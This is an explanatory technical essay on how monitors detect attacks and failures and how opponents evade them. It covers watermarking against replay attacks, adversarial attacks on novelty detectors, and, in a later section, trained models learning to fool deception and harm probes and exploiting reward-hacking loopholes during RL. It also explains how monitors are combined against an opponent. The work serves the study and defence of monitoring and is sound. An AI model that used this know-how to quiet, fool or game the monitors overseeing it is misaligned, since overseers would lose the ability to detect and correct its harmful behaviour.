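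How hard it is for an attacker to evade detection depends on the monitor. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish static monitors, which check whether the readings at one moment are consistent with each other, from dynamic ones, which also check how the readings change over time. A static monitor misses any interference with the machine itself. If a robot slips and two accurate sensors both report its true position, their readings agree, so the static monitor finds nothing wrong. A dynamic monitor can detect that the movement doesn't fit the machine's normal behaviour.

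Extra sensors also help. If three sensors measure the robot's position, false readings pass the static check only if all three change together. Identifying a falsified sensor takes more sensors than detecting that one has been falsified. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some set of k falsified components is impossible to identify if and only if some set of at most 2k is impossible to detect. If there are two position sensors and one is falsified, their readings disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. A third sensor makes it possible to tell, because the two correct sensors agree with each other.

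The simplest way to produce plausible readings is to replay old ones. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) recount how the Stuxnet worm hid its damage to Iranian centrifuges by looping 21 seconds of earlier readings. A recording can look normal because a machine in steady operation produces readings with the same statistics from day to day. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains when a residual test can still catch a replay. When the replay begins, the observer's estimate differs from the one it had when the recording was made. The test eventually detects a long replay if this difference grows, but it is useless if the difference dies away.

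### A secret signal in the actions

Physical watermarking makes today's readings differ from yesterday's in a way that only the defender can predict. The controller adds a small random variation eₜ to each command and keeps its value secret:

uₜ = g(z₀, …, zₜ) + eₜ

Here g is the normal control rule and z₀ to zₜ are the reported readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar first analyse a machine with a single state x, which changes according to xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + wₜ₊₁, where w is random noise. The controller takes each new reading and subtracts what the model predicts without the secret variation:

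rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b g(z₀, …, zₜ)

If the sensor readings have not been falsified, r equals b eₜ + wₜ₊₁. The controller therefore checks whether the average of r² equals the variance of the noise plus that of b e, and whether the average of (r − b e)² equals the variance of the noise alone. Suppose b = 1, the noise w has variance 1 and the secret variation e has variance 0.1.

| Reported readings | Average of r² | Average of (r − b e)² |
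|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Simulated without the secret variation | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Replayed, with an old secret variation | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A replay passes the first check because its variation is the right size, but it fails the second because that variation is old. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if readings pass both checks indefinitely, any distortion they add to the noise has an average power of zero. The sensor measures only the sum of the noise and the secret variation, so it cannot alter one without disturbing the other.

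The defence makes control slightly worse all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking. If the control rule is g = f z, the average squared deviation of the machine from its target is

(σ_w² + b² σ_e²) / (1 − (a + b f)²)

where σ_w² and σ_e² are the variances of the noise and the secret variation. With the values above, and a + b f = 0.5, the watermark raises this from 1.33 to 1.47, or by 10%. The second average then needs about 450 steps before a replay stands out by three standard errors. A watermark with four times the variance needs only about 28 steps but makes the deviation 40% worse.

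Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, ask how to get the most detection for a given loss. With several actuators, the watermark has a covariance matrix U, and both the loss and their measure of detectability are linear in it. They choose U to

maximise tr(U P) subject to tr(U X) ≤ δ

where P describes how clearly each variation shows in the readings, X describes what it costs, δ is the permitted loss and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The best solution puts all the variation in one direction. Suppose a unit of variation in steering is worth 4 for detection and costs 2, while a unit in speed is worth 3 and costs 1. With a budget of 1, steering gives 2 and speed gives 3, so the whole watermark should go into speed. Liu and colleagues also show how a system can learn the necessary parameters while it runs, since engineers often do not know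 them exactly.

Pasqualetti and colleagues nevertheless prove that secret test signals do not help in the worst case. In a linear system, the effects of the interference and the test signal add up, so an opponent who can add a consistent error to the true response does not need to know the test signal. Test signals can detect replay because replay replaces the true response.

This does not contradict the guarantee from Satchidanandan and Kumar, who assume that the actuators are honest and, for their claims about performance, that the machine is stable. In a stable machine, an error that follows the machine's own dynamics dies out. But if the warehouse robot starts 2 m from where it should be, it stays 2 m off. If every reading is wrong by the same 2 m from the start, all the robot's movements still look right, including the secret ones. The robot needs another check on its position, such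 as a floor marker that a separate sensor reads.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the analysis of watermarking's detection and cost from linear to nonlinear systems. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) describes tests of watermarking on a laboratory transport system and then on a real autonomous vehicle. According to the survey, the method only detects an attack, so designers still have to decide how to respond. If the model of the machine is a neural network, its prediction errors act as extra noise, and a poor model needs a stronger watermark.

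### Testing a detector against someone who knows it

Natural novelty, such as fog, does not depend on the detector, but an informed attacker can look for the pixels that a novelty score neglects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size. Small random changes to the pixels partly cancel out. If changes of the same size all push the score in one direction, it moves about 55 times as far (√3,072).

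Good results on naturally occurring unfamiliar inputs are therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist deliberate attacks. *HALO* (2025) compares seven detectors. One, trained on examples of unfamiliar images, excelled on unaltered images but had no meaningful robustness under attack. Another withstood some attacks that disguised new images as familiar ones, but failed when familiar images were altered to look new, which is how an outsider would cause false alarms. Testing only the first kind of attack would have missed that failure.

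What the opponent knows about the detector matters as much as the direction of the attack. *RODEO* (2025) introduces a detector designed for robustness and tests it on CIFAR-10 photographs, treating one kind of object at a time as familiar. Its average AUROC was 0.874 on unaltered images, 0.856 against an opponent without access to the detector's internals, and 0.693 against the strongest attack with access. When cats were the familiar class, AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Testing only without access would have suggested that attacks hardly affected the detector.

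### Detecting an altered image and classifying it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting an altered image is closely linked to classifying it correctly, though many researchers had assumed that detection must be much easier. A classifier that can also reject images is robust at distance ε around an image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance.

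From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 and someone has altered an image by 4. The original is within 4 of the altered version and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an image the detector accepts. That image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. The detector is robust over that distance, so the label must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

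Readers can use this result to check claims about detectors. One paper claimed that its detector had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half the distance, 1.45, where the best classifier then known reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

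The theorem does not rule out robust detection. The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use with a neural network, so a good detector need not lead to a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that a detector that implies such a robust classifier should still arouse suspicion, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust even with unlimited computing time. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, in which two steps of 4 never end more than 8 from the start. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not qualify. The theorem covers only altered versions of images that have a correct label, not new kinds of object for which the classifier has no label.

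### When training rewards a quiet monitor

Suppose a system does something undesirable in half of its rollouts, and the monitor gives those rollouts an average score of 0.8 and the rest 0. If training subtracts the score from the reward, the average penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training can reduce the penalty to 0.08 by making the behaviour rarer (0.1 × 0.8) or by lowering the score for the same behaviour (0.5 × 0.16). In the second case, the behaviour is as common as before but the warning is much weaker. Training can also shift the system towards forms of the behaviour that the monitor already failed to detect.

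Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these effects mathematically. If a probe's score enters training only as a reward, training acts directly on which outputs the model produces. If training also follows the gradient through the probe, it directly adjusts the activations that the probe reads. In one experiment, they told a model to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the answer. In another, they trained models to give fewer harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probe and a newly fitted one worked after training.

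| Measure | Original probe, before training | Original probe, score as reward only | Original probe, gradient through the probe | New probe, gradient through the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Probes fitted to other layers before training also got worse, so using an old probe from another layer is not a reliable fix. Newly fitted probes still worked, so the information was still present in a different form.

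Fel and colleagues passed the same stored examples through each trained model, which shows whether a probe can still detect the behaviour in those examples. An operator also needs to know whether the probe would catch new forms of the behaviour that appeared during training, and these tests do not show that.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also compares fixed and changing probes, and reports that models soon satisfied fixed probes completely while remaining harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much rarer, though many of the replacements were garbled text. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and the answers stayed coherent. Newly fitted probes could still detect both properties about as well as before.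 Training on a signal can therefore help, but the operator needs fresh labelled examples to fit new probes that restore the warning.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that using a score only as a reward gave less protection. They trained a small language model on programming tasks with a loophole that earned reward. Penalties from a probe changed the activations it read, even without a gradient through the probe, and most runs still exploited the loophole. The probe was trained on other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Probes trained on the same task suppressed use of the loophole, but in new training runs the activations still shifted away from what the probe could read.

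The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Building such a monitor requires already knowing the right answers, but the comparison suggests that designers should consider how predictable a monitor's errors are.

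The researchers also tried dropping flagged rollouts from training instead of penalising them. When probes did the flagging, this prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still learn from bad rollouts the probe missed. Dropping rollouts brought no benefit when language models did the flagging.

Keeping a signal out of training removes this direct pressure, but the signal can still become invalid over time. Ordinary retraining also changes the features, and Krumpl and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends on them. Developers can also reintroduce the pressure unknowingly through selection, for example by training 20 versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest alarms.

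A probe that fails after training may also have measured the wrong thing from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses reports that deception probes did worse than guessing after training that never used the probes. If the model always gave the true answer in the probe's training examples because it was told to, the probe cannot distinguish "this is true" from "this is what I was told to say". Developers should therefore check a probe on examples where the two differ before blaming training for its failure.

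### When two monitors are better than one

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes, and the monitors' errors are independent. The table shows how well different rules for combining them perform and what an opponent has to do to defeat each rule.

| Alarm when | Failures missed | False alarms | To hide a failure | To cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
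| The only monitor fires | 10% | 5% | Quiet it | Trigger it |
| Either of two fires (OR) | 1% | 9.75% | Quiet both | Trigger one |
| Both of two fire (AND) | 19% | 0.25% | Quiet one | Trigger both |
| Two of three fire | 2.8% | 0.7% | Quiet two | Trigger two |

An OR rule makes failures harder to hide but false alarms easier to cause, and an AND rule does the reverse. FIPER's AND rule, which removed many accidental false alarms, would therefore be a weak defence against someone trying to hide a failure. Two out of three is the only rule in the table that forces an opponent to influence two monitors both to hide a failure and to cause a false alarm.

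All these figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent. If two monitors always make the same errors, an OR rule still misses 10%. Accidental errors can be close to independent. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, the input-side and activation monitors both caught the error on 1.0% of the images, close to the 0.8% expected from independent detection.

We can infer little from that result about how the monitors would perform against an opponent, because both read the same camera image. An opponent who controls the image needs to find only one that triggers neither monitor. Even if the monitors' errors are independent and an OR rule misses only 1% of failures, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance that at least one goes unnoticed. Limiting the number of attempts and treating repeated alarms from one source as a warning in themselves may help more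 than adding another score from the same camera. If another monitor used a different sensor, the opponent would have to tamper with that sensor too.

Training pressure can defeat several monitors at once. Models learned to satisfy a set of 16 fixed probes joined by an OR rule, though all 16 read the same layer. Monitors that use separate models can also fail together. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge until its accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A monitor kept out of training is a better safeguard if it also relies on different evidence, such as a direct check of whether the task was done.

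An operator can set different rules for different responses. The warehouse robot could slow down when either monitor raises an alarm and stop only when both do. An outsider who can trigger only one monitor could then slow the robot but not stop it. Silencing only one monitor would prevent the stop, but the robot would still be moving slowly when it reached the rack.
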